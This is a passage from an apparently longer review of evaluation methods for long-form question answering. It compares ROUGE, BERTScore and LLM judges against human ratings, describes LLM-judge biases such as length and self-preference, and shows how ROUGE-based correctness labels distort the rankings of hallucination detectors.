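For ASQA, the choice makes little difference to the order. Disambig-F1's agreement with human judges falls from 92.9 in Stelmakh and colleagues' study to 23.0 here, roughly the drop one would expect when each score covers a single answer. The earlier study averaged automatic scores over hundreds of questions, and its systems ranged from T5 without retrieved passages to trained writers with a list of facts.

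Exact match agreed with human judges much better than Disambig-F1 did, although it can't detect whether a date is attached to the right event. It doesn't use a reader model that could misread the answer, and fluent chat models may seldom put the right name in the wrong place. Xian and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that it checks only the short answers.

The figures for single models are noisy. ROUGE-L's correlation was 53.3 on answers from Mistral 7B and −2.4 on answers from Llama 3 8B, but there were only about 49 ASQA answers per model, so each figure has a standard error of about 14 points.

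The other two datasets show how much the type of question matters. The figures are again Spearman correlations, with the reported pooled value first and the mean across the seven models in brackets.

| Score | ANTIQUE (open-ended questions) | WikiEval (one definite answer) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −7.9 (5.7) | 55.8 (56.7) |
| BERTScore | −24.4 (2.3) | 55.5 (56.2) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.0 (61.0) | 51.4 (47.9) |
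| GPT-4o with detailed criteria | 85.2 (70.6) | 49.0 (46.0) |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did at least as well as GPT-4o, at almost no cost. On ANTIQUE, it was useless. Among answers from the same model, ROUGE-L and BERTScore had, on average, almost no correlation with people's ratings. When answers from all the models were pooled, both correlations were negative, so these scores tended to be higher for the models that people rated lower. Averaging over more questions can't remove this kind of error.

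### Biases of LLM judges

GPT-4o leads the other scores by a wide margin on ANTIQUE, but LLM judges can be biased toward long answers. Xian and colleagues found that Claude 3.5's scores rose with answer length on ASQA and WikiEval. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave roughly the same average score at every length, but they rarely gave a long answer a very low score. On ANTIQUE, scores rose more steeply with length for the LLM judges than for people. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that the judges have no significant length bias, but they report one in both their analysis and their conclusion. ROUGE-L has the opposite bias, so a system that writes too much could do badly on ROUGE-L and well with an LLM judge solely because its answers are long.

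LLM judges also tend to favour their own answers. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 answer ASQA questions and then judge the answers in pairs. When Gemini compared its own answers with GPT-4o's, it gave itself a win rate of 0.47, while GPT-4o and Claude gave it about 0.26. Against Claude's answers, Gemini gave itself 0.39, and the other two judges gave it 0.16 and 0.06. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, with Claude 3.5 first. Xian and colleagues therefore recommend using several judges and relying on rankings more than on scores.

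Small changes in the setup can also affect rankings. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 0.3 didn't change any model's rank on ASQA, where scores ranged from 3.0 to 8.7. On WikiEval, where scores ranged only from 6.6 to 8.6, the same change moved GPT-4o's own answers from fourth place to sixth.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists earlier evidence of other biases. LLM judges gave higher marks to well-formatted answers, to answers from related models and to answers that didn't express uncertainty. The last bias is worrying when the judge is checking correctness, because a model can sound certain about a wrong date.

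LLM judges are harsher than people on some tasks and more generous on others. Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores on ASQA clustered around 3 and people's around 5. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an LLM judge with researchers who checked whether the cited sources supported claims in machine-written reports. In 85% of the disagreements, the LLM judge had accepted a claim that the researchers found not fully supported. Excluding one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often couldn't understand, the LLM judge and the researchers agreed on 75% of claims.

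Agreement among LLM judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Krishnappa and colleagues had three open models grade 10,000 answers to Reddit questions. The models' agreement was 0.90 on relevance and 0.85 on faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar training could make the same mistakes, and this comparison wouldn't reveal them.

### A harder test with close pairs

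*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons, of which 6,130 are in English from Reddit and 1,193 are in Chinese from university and school examinations. The human answers in a pair had similar votes or marks, and the machine answers came from two models of similar ability, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Experts checked a reference answer for every question, and annotators then used it to choose the more complete and accurate answer or declare a tie.

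The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method matched the annotators, averaged over the two languages. The last column leaves out the pairs that annotators called a tie.

| Method | All pairs (%) | Without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 47.7 | 49.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | – |
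| o1-mini | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | – |
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9 | – |

The ROUGE score here is ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, whereas the ASQA studies used ROUGE-L. The best LLM judge in the main comparison was o1-mini, a 2024 model. Fan, Ling and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately, and GPT-5 scored less than two points higher than o1-mini. Stronger models have come out since, so 62.5% may understate how well LLM judges perform in late 2026.

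Choosing the longer answer agreed with Xu and colleagues' experts 68% of the time, but it agreed with the annotators here in fewer than half of the comparisons. These annotators had a reference and instructions to ignore useless or wordy material, which would remove much of the advantage of length.

LLM judges were particularly weak at recognizing ties, because they nearly always picked a winner. When people rated two answers as equal, the best LLM judge agreed in only 9.2% of English cases and 14.6% of Chinese cases. A developer comparing two equally good systems could therefore see a difference that people wouldn't.

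The close pairs account for part of the low scores. On Xu and colleagues' expert pairs, GPT-4o matched the experts 70.0% of the time and GPT-5 68.9%, while the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. Combining several evaluators also helped in English, where ChatEval, a method built on GPT-4o, reached 70.7%, compared with 83.3% for people. In Chinese, ChatEval reached only 49.9%.

Fan, Ling and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two judge models. Most errors came from misidentifying the key points or from failing to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material. In one example, the question is how police track down a fugitive. The reference mentions the fugitive's relatives and friends, television appeals, licence plate scanners and social media. One answer begins with friends and family, and the other with phone tracking. GPT-4o chose the answer about phones, partly because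 it claimed that the reference described credit card tracking as ineffective, though the reference doesn't mention credit cards.

### When ROUGE decides which answers count as correct

A score that agrees poorly with human judges can distort research that uses it only as a tool. Hallucination detectors, for example, use signs such as low confidence to flag false answers from a language model. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have labeled them by whether their ROUGE-L score passes a threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5.

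The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* recalculated AUROC for six detectors, replacing the ROUGE labels with verdicts from GPT-4o mini. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

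| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | patterns in the model's internal states | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | consistency of internal states across answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how unlikely the model's own words were | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | how much the meaning varies across ten answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
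| LN-Entropy | uncertainty about the words, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | spread of internal states in one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth among the detectors with ROUGE labels and first with the LLM judge's labels. eRank looks excellent with ROUGE labels, but no detector does with the judge's labels. Perplexity's performance falls by 31% of its starting value. The study's summary gives this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure.

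The effect depends on how the model writes. On the same questions, perplexity's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.709 to 0.700. Showing the models five examples of the expected answer format also narrowed the gap for most detectors, probably because the answers became more like the short references. For Mistral, though, most of the gap remained.

Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to check the labels. GPT-4o mini's agreement with them was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14. These figures exaggerate the usual difference because the researchers chose the sample to represent cases where ROUGE and the LLM judge disagreed. A larger study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem. In it, four people labeled each of 450 answers to factual questions.

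| Way of labelling an answer as correct | Cohen's kappa with each person |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L recall of 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

A ROUGE-L recall of 1 means that the answer contains every word of the reference in order, whatever else it contains. This is nearly the same as exact match, which also did well on ASQA. Most of ROUGE-L's problems with short references come from the precision term in F1.

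Santilli and colleagues also showed why bad labels can change the ranking of detectors. Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to a detector's scores push its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any detector. A detector gains an unfair advantage when it shares a bias with the labels. For example, one simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word of its answer, and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five words and 0.12 for twenty, so the detector gives long answers worse scores. ROUGE-L with a short reference also penalises long answers, so the two agree whether or not the answers are false.

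Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors on four datasets and four models, and found that the ranking depended on the labelling method. A detector that only counted words did well when the labels came from ROUGE but came last when they came from an LLM judge. *The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful. Even with an LLM judge's labels, the average length of Mistral's answers gave an AUROC of 0.713, slightly better than Eigenscore's 0.694. Wrong answers in those tests tended to be longer, so length can still help detect them without ROUGE labels.

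Someone could favour a particular detector by choosing the labelling method that suits it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that this can lift a detector into the top three.

Recent papers still use ROUGE labels. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) used them for three sets of text questions. *FUSE* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, leads at each of several ROUGE-L thresholds. Testing several thresholds is better than relying on one, but it doesn't rule out length bias, because all of them could share it.

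LLM judges are a good replacement only if they are asked the right question. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. The answers came from three small open models. In one prompt, the researchers asked the LLM judge whether the reference supported the answer. In another, they told it to object only to claims that contradicted the reference or were false. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa across the three models' answers.

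| Source of the labels | Support from the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |

A second person agreed with the first at 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers, so the best results come close to human agreement. ROUGE-L reached only 0.35 to 0.47, even after Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each model. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.07, an answer of up to 27 words passes if it contains a one-word reference, so the tuned score is little more than a check for that word.

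GPT-5.4's figures were low almost entirely because it rejected correct answers. With the first prompt and the one-sentence reference about American cars, an LLM judge could reject Candidate C because the reference doesn't mention Racine or Studebaker. In a separate test, Valjakka and colleagues removed such extra details from answers that had been judged with the first prompt, and the share of correct answers wrongly rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

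The references in all these tests of correctness labels were short, and Valjakka and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.
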